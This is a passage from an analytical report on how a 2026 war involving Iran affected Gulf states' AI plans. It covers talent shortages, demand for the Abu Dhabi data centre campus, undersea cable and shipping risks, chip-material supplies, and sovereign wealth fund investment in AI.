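The UAE has also tried to train its own specialists. In 2019 it founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, the first graduate university devoted to AI. But independent researchers said the university had overstated the performance of K2 Think, a reasoning model it launched in September 2025. Others told DW anonymously that Jais, an Arabic model from the UAE, gave "surprisingly poor" results. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, said the region mostly used models and methods from elsewhere and depended on foreign experts and universities for advanced research.

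This dependence is less of a problem for Stargate UAE than for local companies. OpenAI develops its models mainly in the United States, and a data centre mostly needs electricians, cooling engineers and network technicians. A bank in Dubai that wants to build its own AI product needs people with the skills to do it, and most of them could work in London or Singapore instead.

### Recruitment and departures during the war

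Recruiters gave conflicting accounts of hiring in the first weeks of the war. Trefor Murphy, head of the recruitment firm Cooper Fitch, told EnterpriseAM that no client had cancelled its hiring plans. Another agency reported fairly strong demand. But some technology recruiters told Business Insider (2026) that clients had suspended hiring. Vahid Haghzare, a director of a Dubai recruitment agency, said his firm had been receiving more applications than it could process, but that the number had since slumped.

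These are anecdotes from people who earn money by filling jobs. They do not necessarily contradict each other, because Murphy described demand from employers, while Haghzare described interest from applicants. A fall in applications is the more serious problem for a country that is already short of specialists. Murphy himself thought that skilled people would reconsider if they no longer felt their families were safe.

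About 30,000 British residents were outside the UAE by early April, according to *Financial Times* data cited in The New Arab's *One in eight Britons left UAE amid Iran war* (2026). The article puts this at 10–15% of long-term British residents. Before the war, migration added 200,000 to 300,000 people a year to the UAE's population, so 30,000 is equal to one to two months of that growth. But the figure covers only one nationality, and some of these people had probably left for only a few weeks.

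bne IntelliNews' *Dubai faces expat exodus as war shatters safe-haven reputation* (2026) called the departures Dubai's largest outflow of foreign residents in decades. It said this on 19 March, less than three weeks into the war, when nobody could yet tell how many people would return. The government seems to have taken the problem seriously. By May it was studying tax breaks and simpler procedures to bring professionals back, according to The New Arab's *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (2026).

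None of these figures separates AI engineers from teachers, bankers or hotel managers. The war probably made specialists harder to recruit in the spring, but it is too early to say whether the UAE has lost its lead in attracting them. Stanford's migration figures for 2026 should be much better evidence than the recruiters' impressions.

### Turning chips into services

Before a ministry can use a data centre's chips, an operator has to connect thousands of them and load a trained model. A cloud company then sells access to the model, often charging by the amount of text it processes and generates. The ministry's own engineers have to link its records and software to the model, test the results and train staff.

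An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help, takes more work to set up, and buying more chips does not speed up that work. If an agent approves payments, for example, somebody must decide how much it may spend, when it needs a person's approval and who is responsible for its mistakes. Al Jaafari, who runs an AI company, argues that only experienced engineers can do this. He cites a LinkedIn survey in which more than half of recruiters in the Middle East and North Africa struggled to find candidates with the technical skills they needed.

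The UAE has set ambitious deadlines for adopting AI despite the war. In April 2026 the federal government announced that it would use AI agents in 50% of its sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In May, Dubai's crown prince also gave the emirate's private sector two years to adopt AI agents. Dubai Chambers, which represents businesses there, has since set up training programmes, business incubators and funding.

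Both announcements are targets, and the government's 50% could mislead, because a department might add an agent to half its services while staff still did nearly all the work. There is better evidence of adoption before the war. The National reports that Stanford's index put the UAE among the world's most active users of AI. Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, which uses AI, already offered nearly a thousand government services, according to Alexander. But the number of services does not show how many people use them or how much computing they need.

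Even very heavy AI use within the UAE would not use the campus's full capacity. All the country's data centres together drew an average of about 340 MW in 2025, so a 5 GW campus would use roughly 15 times as much. Divided among the UAE's roughly 11 million people, 5 GW is about 450 watts each, or several desktop computers per person running constantly.

### Who would pay for the computing

The campus therefore needs foreign customers, which the plan always assumed it would have. *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), a report by the state news agency WAM, said American companies could use the site to serve the "Global South". G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. If the two companies pay rent for the whole site, they bear the risk of low use until their contracts end. Slow adoption of AI by UAE ministries would hardly affect that rental income.

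G42 also hopes that the UAE will sell AI services abroad. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes notes that this is an estimate of potential reach and that no method for it has been published. G42's announcement of the campus names no overseas customers and gives no forecast of export revenue.

One way to export is to serve foreign governments from Abu Dhabi. G42's "Digital Embassies" framework, launched in January 2026, offers other countries data embassies with computing as well as storage. Iran struck the AWS sites in the UAE weeks later, so governments have the same reason as in Bahrain to want a second copy of their data elsewhere.

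G42 can instead build in the customer's own country, which avoids that danger but gives up the advantage of Gulf power. Alexander reports that G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras agreed to supply India with a supercomputer, and that G42 signed a data centre agreement in Vietnam. Its best-known foreign project, a 1 GW geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya announced with Microsoft in 2024, has failed, at least for now. DW reports that the $1 billion plan was called off in May 2026. The war may have had little to do with this, since Alexander describes the project as apparently on hold.

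Companies and analysts have mostly answered doubts about the UAE's plans by stressing commitment to them. Speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Soliman told DW that the UAE still had the energy, land and political will to build on a large scale. These statements give reason to expect construction to continue, but it remains unclear from them who the customers for the last few gigawatts would be. Bardsley (2026) reported in *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* that some analysts expected demand to level out in the coming years.

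Abu Dhabi can limit this risk by building in stages. According to a September report, it is already revising the campus plan because of the war (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). If it finished Stargate UAE and waited for firm customers before building the other 4 GW, it would also have more time to build the power plants and recruit the engineers.

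## Undersea cables, shipping and chip materials

Foreign customers would reach the Abu Dhabi campus mainly through undersea cables, and most of the heavy equipment for building it comes by ship. Iran can threaten both the cables and the ships. The war also disrupted supplies of helium and other materials that the chip industry buys from the Gulf.

### The routes through Hormuz and the Red Sea

Undersea cables are bundles of glass fibres that carry data as pulses of light. They carry around 99% of global internet traffic, according to a United Nations agency cited in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Cables from countries inside the Gulf run through the Strait of Hormuz towards Asia and Africa. Traffic for Europe usually goes round Arabia, up the Red Sea and across Egypt to the Mediterranean.

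CSIS describes the cables linking Gulf data centres to Africa and Asia as passing through both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, but exposure varies a lot by country. Mauldin (2026) explains in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, that most of the UAE's cables come ashore at Fujairah, outside the strait, and most of Saudi Arabia's on its Red Sea coast. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar rely more on Hormuz. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* goes too far in stating that these three and Iraq depend on it entirely, because Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar also have land connections to Saudi Arabia. Those connections may be too small to carry all the traffic if several sea cables fail at once.

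Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through Hormuz, so cutting every cable there would hurt the Gulf but barely affect anyone else. The Red Sea route matters more. Mauldin told Reuters that it accounts for about 3% of international demand and 10% of traffic between regions. The law firm Steptoe puts the route's share at 17% of global data traffic, but Mauldin's lower figure is probably better because his firm, TeleGeography, specialises in measuring cable capacity.

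The cables in the strait are also unusually close together. Companies need a permit to lay cable in a country's waters, and because of long-standing problems with Iran, they laid all of these cables on the Omani side. One ship dragging its anchor could therefore cut several.

### The Red Sea cuts of 2024 and 2025

An accident of this kind happened in the Red Sea in early 2024. Yemen's Houthi rebels, who are allied with Iran, hit the cargo ship Rubymar. In the two weeks before it sank, the ship dragged its anchor and damaged three cables. The first cable returned to service only in July (Solon and Hatem, 2024, *Damaged Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea*).

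Four more Red Sea cables failed in September 2025. Internet users in the UAE complained of slower speeds, and Kuwait reported disruption from the loss of the FALCON cable, according to Fortune (2025). Repairing three of the four took five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

These repairs took months instead of the usual weeks because crews had to wait for permits and because a repair ship has to stay still over the break, which makes it an easy target. In a war, the length of an outage may matter more than the number of cables cut.

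### Stalled construction and Iranian threats

The war's clearest effect on cables has been to stop companies laying new ones. Pearls, a branch of Meta's 2Africa cable system, was to connect Oman, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraq. In March the French company laying it, Alcatel Submarine Networks, declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from fulfilling its contracts. Total Telecom reports that the company's ship was stranded at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. According to Gulf Times, much of the cable had already been laid, but it did not yet reach all its landing stations.

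The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters* found no deliberate attack on undersea cables in the first weeks of the war. Iran's threats came later. On 9 May a military spokesman said Iran would "impose fees on internet cables", The National (2026) reported. Officials and state-linked media also suggested giving Iranian firms control of cable maintenance, according to Scientific American. Iran has little legal basis for either demand where the cables lie in Omani waters, because coastal states control the seabed only in their own territorial sea.

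The Israeli maritime data company Windward said the threat of fees had led Alcatel to pause all its repairs in the region, and that new faults "could now become permanent". This seems exaggerated, because Alcatel had already stopped laying cable in March and the UAE-based company E-Marine is responsible for repairs in the Gulf. But E-Marine had only one of its five ships inside the Gulf in mid-March, so several breaks at once could have taken a very long time to fix.

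In October the threats became more specific. A senior IRGC official said Iran could target seven cables under the strait, though the International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) counts only five active systems there. Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to hit cables if the United States and Israel attacked again, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute saw the threats as a way to get Gulf governments and American companies to press Trump not to resume the war.

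Windward then tracked three tankers under American sanctions and an Iranian fishing boat near cables in the Gulf of Oman. All four sailed normally until they reached the cables, then slowed, circled or switched off their tracking signals. Windward thought they might be mapping the routes or planting explosives. Sanctioned tankers often switch off their signals to hide oil sales, which could explain part of this behaviour but not why it began at the cables. Landing the UAE's cables at Fujairah protects them from trouble in the strait but not in the Gulf of Oman.

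A new cable fault in the region is still weak evidence of sabotage, because fishing, anchors and other human accidents cause 70–80% of the 150–200 cable faults worldwide each year. In November Pakistan's telecoms regulator announced a fault on the SEA-ME-WE 5 cable, about 11 km offshore, according to The Peninsula's *Pakistan says fault reported in international submarine cable system* (2026).

### Which AI work can tolerate a break

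Training a model takes a lot of computing but moves little data in or out of the data centre. The text for training a large model might take up 60 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second, a small fraction of what a modern cable carries, could deliver that in about 80 minutes. The chips can then work for weeks without the link. The finished model might take up 2 terabytes, which the same link could send out in under three minutes. If every cable failed halfway through training, the engineers would need another way to supervise the work, but the training could continue.

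Inference for foreign users needs a constant connection, but not always a high-capacity one. If a million people each received 500 bytes of chatbot text a second, the total would be only 4 gigabits per second. Sending each of them generated video at 5 megabits per second would take more than a thousand times as much. After a partial cut, the remaining cables and land links could probably still carry the text but might not have enough capacity for the video.

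Rerouting also adds delay. If traffic between the UAE and Mumbai had to go through Frankfurt, the minimum round trip would rise from about 20 milliseconds to about 115. That would spoil live translation and other uses that need an immediate response, but it would not matter for jobs such as summarising a million documents overnight.

Marks warns in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that cutting the Gulf's cables would "cripple inference delivery" even if every data centre survived. A complete cut would do so, and that would be a serious failure for the Abu Dhabi campus, which the two governments promoted as a way to serve nearby countries. The operator could limit the loss by using the chips for training until the connection returned, if it had enough chips elsewhere to serve its users.

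### Routes over land

Before the war, Gulf telecoms companies had begun planning routes around the Red Sea. The table below lists the main projects. Slashdot's *Big Tech is Moving Data Through the Gulf Using Fiber-Optic Cables* is the source for the first route, and Hancock (2026), *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race*, is the source for the rest.

| Project | Path | Passages it avoids | Status or timetable |
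|---|---|---|---|
| iQ Networks | Southern Iraq to the Turkish border by land | Red Sea | Carrying traffic; extension across Turkey under way |
| SONIC (Ooredoo and STC) | Jeddah to Oman through Riyadh, 1,931 km by land | Hormuz and the southern Red Sea | Due around February 2027 |
| SilkLink (STC) | Across Syria to the Mediterranean, 4,500 km, $800 million | Red Sea | First phase between August 2027 and early 2028 |
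| WorldLink | UAE to Iraq by sea, then overland to Turkey, $700 million | Red Sea | In phases over five years |
| Fibre in the Gulf (Ooredoo) | Oman to Iraq through Hormuz, then overland to Europe, over $500 million | Red Sea, but not Hormuz | Due in late 2027; ships could not enter the strait in August |

The Iraqi route is the most advanced. Noon Post reports that iQ Networks estimates it would cut the delay between the Gulf and Europe to about 70 milliseconds, from about 150 on some sea routes. This is plausible, since the minimum delay on a direct line from Dubai to Frankfurt is about 50 milliseconds.

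Crews can reach a broken land cable by truck, but land routes are also at risk. Part of the Iraqi network runs beside oil pipelines, which have guards and access roads but could attract attacks in a war over energy. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Hancock that the war had delayed or suspended some of the company's work in Iraq. SilkLink would end at Tartus, and Syria's state telecoms company has blamed sabotage for damage to an undersea cable from there to Egypt, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.

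SONIC looks safest from Iran because it runs only through Saudi Arabia and Oman. Traffic for Europe would still have to continue from Jeddah through the northern Red Sea and Egypt, unless it switched to another land route. No single project solves the problem, but several would make it much harder for one attack or accident to isolate the Gulf. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on sea and land connections across the Middle East by 2030.

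### Getting servers and heavy equipment into the Gulf

David Bellman of SynMax told EnterpriseAM that data centres have the advantage of not relying on international shipping. This is mostly true of finished data centres, which get their power from the grid, but not of data centres under construction.

The most valuable equipment can come by air. If an AI rack draws 130 kW and weighs 1.5 tonnes, a gigawatt of racks weighs about 12,000 tonnes, or a little over 100 loads for a large cargo plane. Flying them in is expensive, but the cost is small compared with the price of the chips. Marks notes that airspace across the Middle East closed in the first week of the war, so this route was not always available.

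Generators, transformers and large chillers can weigh tens of tonnes each and normally come by sea. With Hormuz closed, shippers can unload them at Fujairah or in Oman and truck them the rest of the way. But cargo through the UAE's alternative ports fell from 13.7 million tons to 6.3 million during the war, according to DW. Fujairah is much smaller than Jebel Ali, Dubai's main port, and shipowners and insurers may consider it almost as dangerous as the strait.

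Saudi Arabia has a better alternative, because trucks can carry containers the 1,300 km from Jeddah to Dammam in less than 24 hours. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Alternatives to Oil and Container Routes of the Strait of Hormuz* estimates that this route could handle about 5 million standard containers a year in both directions. Data centre equipment would need only a tiny share of that, but would have to compete for trucks with food and everything else the Gulf normally imports by sea. Jeddah is also on the Red Sea, so ships from Asia must either pass Yemen or sail round Africa and through the Suez Canal.

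The steep fall in solar panel imports in the spring suggests that these routes did not make up for the lost trade, although some buyers may have just postponed their orders. Small projects could still finish, and in July the Qatari developer Meeza completed a 4 MW expansion nine months early, probably with equipment that had mostly arrived before the war. Large sites are more vulnerable because a missing transformer can leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

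### Helium and circuit boards

A shortage of chip materials would delay data centres everywhere, including those in the Gulf, which need the same chips. Unlike cut cables or closed ports, it would not put the Gulf at a disadvantage against its rivals.

Chip makers use helium to cool silicon wafers during manufacturing because it conducts heat well and does not react with other chemicals. Optical fibre manufacturers also need it, according to DW. Qatar separates helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan and supplies about 30% of the world's helium, according to US Geological Survey figures in Fortune (2026). *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) puts Qatar's 2025 output at 63 million cubic metres, or a third of the world total.

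Qatar halted production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks, taking about 5 million cubic metres of helium a month off the market. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* describes Qatar's Ras Laffan as one of only two plants able to make helium pure enough for chips. If so, chip makers lost a larger share of their supply than other users did.

Missile strikes on 18 March then did longer-lasting damage. They cut Qatar's capacity to produce liquefied gas by 17%, according to *Helium under pressure*, a publication from QFC, Qatar's state-backed business centre. If helium output fell in proportion, the lasting loss would be 5–6% of world supply, far less than the third that disappeared in March. Qatar would still have to get its remaining helium out of the Gulf, and it cannot wait indefinitely for the strait to open because liquid helium slowly boils away even in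 insulated containers.

China and South Korea each buy more than half their helium from Qatar. But EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reported that the South Korean memory maker SK hynix said it had other suppliers and enough in stock, and that Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, expected no notable effect. South Korea had started to diversify its supply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused a similar shortage in 2022. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026) reported that on 27 March, more than three weeks after the shutdown, gas companies were still trying to assure chip makers that there would be no disruption. Stocks and other suppliers therefore seem to have kept the largest chip makers supplied beyond the two weeks in EMSNow's headline. QFC expected more serious constraints if the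 disruption lasted through the end of the summer.

Chip makers depend on the region for more than helium. South Korea gets 90% of its imported bromine, another chip-making material, from Israel. Taiwan buys about a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar, so its chip factories could run short of electricity even if they had plenty of helium.

The war also disrupted the petrochemical complex at Jubail in Saudi Arabia, which supplies a high-purity resin for printed circuit boards, the layered sheets that connect the components in a server. EnterpriseAM reported in May that copper foil prices had risen by roughly 30% and total input costs for some boards by as much as 40%. The war cannot be the only cause, because demand from AI companies was already pushing prices up and copper foil does not come from Jubail. The effect on the price of an AI server is small. If circuit boards made up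 3% of the price, a 40% increase in their cost would make the server about 1.2% more expensive.

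## State budgets and sovereign wealth funds

Gulf governments can afford slightly more expensive servers, but the war also cut the oil and gas income that finances their AI plans. *From war shock to comeback* (Salman, 2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the six Gulf economies to shrink by 4.8% in 2026. Yet their sovereign wealth funds were on course for their second-busiest investment year on record, because they could draw on decades of savings.

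### How oil money reaches AI companies

A Gulf government gets most of its income from oil and gas, through taxes, royalties and the profits of state companies. It spends most of this on salaries, subsidies, public works and defence. When it has a surplus, it can transfer some of the money to a sovereign wealth fund, which buys shares, bonds, property and whole companies. The fund can invest in AI by buying part of a company such as OpenAI. It can also pay for data centres at home, often through a company it owns, as Saudi Arabia's PIF does with Humain.

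A state's surplus changes by a much larger percentage than its export income. Suppose a state exports 3 million barrels of oil a day at $72 each, which earns it about $79 billion a year. If it spends $63 billion, it has $16 billion left for its sovereign wealth fund. If export income then falls by 20%, the state can still cover its spending but has nothing left for the fund.

Alexander notes that before the war, the IMF expected most Gulf states to run surpluses over the next five years, with $158 billion for the UAE alone. He adds that their sovereign wealth funds receive a lot of cash each year from dividends and returned capital, so they can keep investing even when budgets weaken. He thought some Gulf states might end up better off if oil prices stayed high for long enough.

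### Which states could still export

Higher prices help only exporters that can deliver. In April, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that much of the region's energy was "trapped inside the Gulf" (The National, 2026).

When oil rose from $72 to $120 a barrel, a state could earn its usual income by exporting 60% of its usual volume. A state that lost a third of its export volume would have earned about 11% more than before the war. Prices later settled at 20–40% above their pre-war level, according to IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). At those prices, the same state would have earned 7–20% less than before the war.

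Saudi Arabia's pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu was operating at full capacity in July, according to BNP Paribas' *The conflict in the Middle East* (2026). The UAE can pipe some of its crude from Habshan to Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain depend entirely on the strait for their oil and gas exports, EnterpriseAM reports. Oxford Economics found that the strait's closure had halted those exports, according to GDN Online.

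The table gives the IMF's October forecasts, as reported in *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction* (Gulam, 2026). The last column combines the two years.

| Country | Export route that avoids Hormuz | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Economy in 2027 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Ports outside the strait | 4.1% | 2.2% | 6.4% larger |
| Saudi Arabia | Pipeline to Yanbu | −3.3% | 7.9% | 4.3% larger |
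| UAE | Pipeline to Fujairah | −3.9% | 7.7% | 3.5% larger |
| Bahrain | None | −11.3% | 13.9% | 1.0% larger |
| Qatar | None | −15.6% | 18.8% | 0.3% larger |
| Kuwait | None | −16.7% | 17.1% | 2.5% smaller |

These figures probably overstate the damage to the Saudi treasury. They measure output and leave out price changes, so an economy that sells fewer barrels at a higher price shrinks by this measure even if its income holds up. Deloitte (2026) estimates that Saudi output was 4.8% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier because oil activity fell sharply, while the rest of the economy kept growing. States that kept exporting could gain. The IMF expects Oman's current account, roughly what it earns abroad minus what it spends there, to move from a deficit of 1.1% of GDP in 2025 to a surplus of 5% in 2026.

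The UAE lost less oil income than Qatar or Kuwait, but the rest of its economy was more exposed. Early in the war, Goldman Sachs forecast that if the fighting lasted through April, UAE oil output would fall by 16%, compared with more than 25% in Qatar and Kuwait, according to EnterpriseAM. It also expected the UAE's non-oil economy to shrink by over 6%, a worse fall than in the 2020 pandemic, with tourism, property, logistics and manufacturing among the hardest hit.

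### Why the forecasts kept getting worse

Goldman's main forecast in March assumed that Hormuz would be closed for most of that month and predicted that every Gulf economy would shrink by 2–5%, according to Semafor's *Gulf economies projected to contract because of war* (2026). If the closure lasted until the end of April, the bank expected the economies of Qatar and Kuwait to shrink by 14%. Reports differ on its long-war forecasts for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. CSIS gives falls of about 3% and 5% respectively, while Semafor gives 5% and 8%. CSIS's figures are closer to the IMF's latest forecasts, even though the strait stayed largely closed until the end of August.

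In April the IMF still expected the Gulf economies to grow by 2% in 2026. By July BNP Paribas expected them to shrink by 0.8%, and by October the IMF expected a 4.8% fall. The forecasts worsened mainly because the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed longer than economists had assumed.

The IMF's forecast of 9.1% growth in 2027 could be wrong for the same reason. It assumes the strait will begin reopening in March 2027 and be close to normal by October, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). The two sides had not reached a settlement by early December.

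Oil exports have recovered faster than diplomacy has progressed, though unevenly. Gulam reports that Gulf crude exports averaged 16.7 million barrels a day in September, or 88% of the pre-war level, but had fallen to 13.4 million by the end of the month. With prices 20–40% higher than before the war, exports at the September average would have earned more than they did before the war, while exports at the end-of-month level, about 70% of the pre-war volume, would have earned slightly less.

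### Deficits, repairs and defence

In July BNP Paribas expected the Gulf states' combined budget deficit to stay below 2% of GDP, or about $46 billion on the bank's figures. Government debt averaged only a little over 30% of GDP, so most of the states could borrow to cover a gap of that size. The deficit may be larger, because BNP Paribas assumed a much milder recession than the IMF now forecasts.

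A lower oil price can also hurt these budgets. The research firm BMI cut its 2026 oil price forecast from $88 to $84 after the interim deal between the United States and Iran. It then raised its forecast for the Middle East and North Africa's budget deficit from 5.7% to 6.2% of GDP, according to Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026). The region includes many poorer countries, so these are not figures for the Gulf states themselves, but a lower price has a similar effect on an oil exporter's budget. A truce that lowers prices helps that budget only if exports recover enough to make up the difference.

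Governments also have to pay for war damage. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz Shock Hits Gulf Economies, Saudi Arabia Takes Center Stage in 2026* (2026) lists defence spending and damaged energy facilities among the pressures on Gulf budgets. Qatar's gas export plants alone could take years to repair. A Gulf official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni that a review of investments was already under way and officials would work out how to make up the losses after the war.

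The sovereign wealth funds may provide some of the money for defence. Mason's *The Power of Capital* finds that the funds' investments are increasingly tied to defence industries. Buying missile interceptors could therefore compete with building data centres for the same savings.

The states differ greatly in how well they can bear these costs. Salman reports that the IMF thinks Saudi Arabia and the UAE have enough in reserve to spend more or tax less for a time. Qatar and Kuwait have lost far more income but have huge funds to draw on.

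Bahrain has neither advantage. It has lower reserves than its neighbours and needs measures to repair its budget, according to Arab News' *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (2026). CSIS reports that the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Bahrain's credit during the war. A lower outlook means that a cut in the rating itself may follow, and it can make borrowing more expensive. Semafor suggested in March that Bahrain might need another bailout from its richer neighbours, which would add to the demands on their money.

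### Whether the funds can pay for the data centres

On paper, the Gulf states can easily afford both the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 6.6 GW target. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the low end of Soliman's estimate, the campus would cost $150 billion, about 3% of the more than $5 trillion that Gulf funds manage. Adding Humain's target brings the cost to $348 billion, or 7%. BNP Paribas puts the funds' assets at just over $4 trillion, which would raise the shares to about 4% and 9%.

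The funds belong to separate states, so Kuwait's savings will not pay for a campus in Abu Dhabi. Most of the money is already invested. A fund can sell shares in a large listed company within days, but selling a port or part of a private company can take months, and rushing a sale usually lowers the price. The fund also gives up the future income from whatever it sells. Governments want to keep some of these savings for future generations and may need some to cover deficits.

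The annual cost is therefore a better test than the share of total assets. If Abu Dhabi built the campus over six years, it would cost $25 billion a year. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund and the most active in the Gulf, had invested slightly more than that, $26.2 billion, across all its deals in the roughly nine months to early October.

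Before the war, the UAE was expected to run a five-year surplus of $158 billion, enough to cover the full $150 billion without selling assets. The war has probably reduced that surplus considerably. If it falls well short, the emirate can build more slowly, borrow, sell assets or bring in other investors.

Abu Dhabi might not have to pay the full $30 billion per gigawatt, because chips make up much of the cost and a tenant can buy its own. Alexander reports that in October 2025 a group including Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 GW of capacity, at a valuation of $40 billion. That is only $8 billion per gigawatt, probably because the price excludes tenants' chips and some of the capacity may not yet exist. If OpenAI and Oracle paid for the chips in Stargate UAE, the Gulf's share of the cost would be much smaller. But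 Soliman found that the Gulf side often provides the project capital to attract American companies, so Abu Dhabi may have to pay for some of the chips.

The funds have made much larger promises abroad. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed about $2.5 trillion in total to US-linked technology investments by early 2026, according to CSIS. That is half of all the assets the Gulf funds manage, or 18 years of investment at the rate expected for 2026, so the pledges are a poor guide to what the funds will spend.

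### What the funds did during the war

Early in the war, analysts expected Gulf investment abroad to slow. DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) suggested in March that the Gulf states might spend more of their money closer to home. According to Semafor, Karen Young of Columbia University wrote that funds might "take longer to make allocation decisions" while defence, economic support and reconstruction took priority.

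The five biggest spenders among the Gulf funds put almost $26 billion into deals between March and May, a higher rate than over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). The National (2026) reported that only the Qatar Investment Authority slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter, which is consistent with Qatar's loss of gas income. Large deals take months to negotiate, so the funds had probably agreed some of these before the war.

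Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). In October the consultancy Global SWF forecast $136 billion for the whole year. That forecast may be too high, because the funds would have to invest about $82 billion in the second half, about 50% more than in the first.

MGX has been the main Gulf investor in the leading AI companies. It contributed to four large funding rounds in 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026):

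| Month | Company | Total raised from all investors | Role of MGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Joint leader |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | Joint leader |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |

The totals are much larger than MGX's own contributions and are a poor guide to its stake in each company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's May round valued the company at $965 billion and that OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion. At Anthropic's valuation, $5 billion would have bought only about 0.5% of the company.

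On 1 July MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for a new AI fund. The money came from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Abu Dhabi had never raised money from outside investors on this scale. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that MGX was already investing the money in OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres.

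The new fund makes MGX less dependent on Abu Dhabi's budget, though some of the money comes from other Gulf governments. MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, so the fund's $49 billion could last about five years. Outside investors also limit what MGX can do with the money. A government might accept a low return on a data centre at home for the sake of jobs or influence, but a foreign pension fund has no reason to, especially if Iran has threatened the site.

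### Whether money went abroad in place of projects at home

Martin reports that nearly half of what Gulf funds invested in 2026 went to the United States. The funds were investing heavily there before the war, so this share alone does not show that they neglected projects at home. MGX had pledged tens of billions of dollars to American data centres as a founding partner of OpenAI's Stargate project. Abu Dhabi's state holding company ADQ had also planned to invest up to $12.5 billion in power for American data centres.

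State-backed companies also kept building the Abu Dhabi campus, with extra protection for workers at the height of the war, according to Fattah and colleagues. Saudi Arabia shows more signs of financial strain, since Humain is seeking outside investors for its data centres. But Humain might want investors to share the risk even if the PIF had plenty of cash.

The war makes foreign investment more attractive for a fund that has to protect a country's savings. A data centre in Texas is out of reach of Iran's drones, and its income does not depend on whether tankers can pass through Hormuz. If the war continues, the Gulf states could keep gaining from AI as investors, even with much less computing at home.

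### The autumn fall in AI shares

Shares in many AI companies fell sharply in the autumn. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. But MGX still had gains on its investment in Anthropic. Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, based on figures from the Associated Press. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares were about 45% above that price, which made Anthropic worth more than twice its May valuation. Early investors usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, however.

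The effect on the other holdings is harder to measure. Investors in xAI presumably now own shares in SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. In June, OpenAI was still planning its listing. A private company has no daily share price, so a fall in OpenAI's value may not show until it next raises money.

A wider fall in share prices would be more dangerous for the Gulf's plans. A 10% loss on the funds' $5 trillion would be $500 billion, more than the estimated cost of the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 6.6 GW combined. If weak demand for AI caused the fall, the funds' stakes in AI companies would lose value just as their data centres at home became hard to lease.

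## How private investors, cloud companies and insurers reacted

The war made some private developers, lenders and American cloud companies slow or stop new investment in Gulf data centres. These companies need a profit, whereas a Gulf government can keep paying for data centres that bring it jobs or influence. The clearest example in May 2026 coverage was the developer Pure Data Center Group (Pure DC), which paused its investment decisions in the Middle East.

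### The reporting of May 2026

CNBC had the best evidence that month of what companies had done. AI-Radar's *Geopolitics and Infrastructure* says that Pure DC, which operates or is developing more than 1 GW across Europe, the Middle East and Asia, would invest no significant new capital until the situation stabilised. Its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, said the pause was temporary, according to The Next Web's account of CNBC's report. Wojtaszek was describing his own company's decision, and a developer has little to gain from telling Gulf governments that it has stopped investing. But this was only one company, and the pause applied to new commitments.

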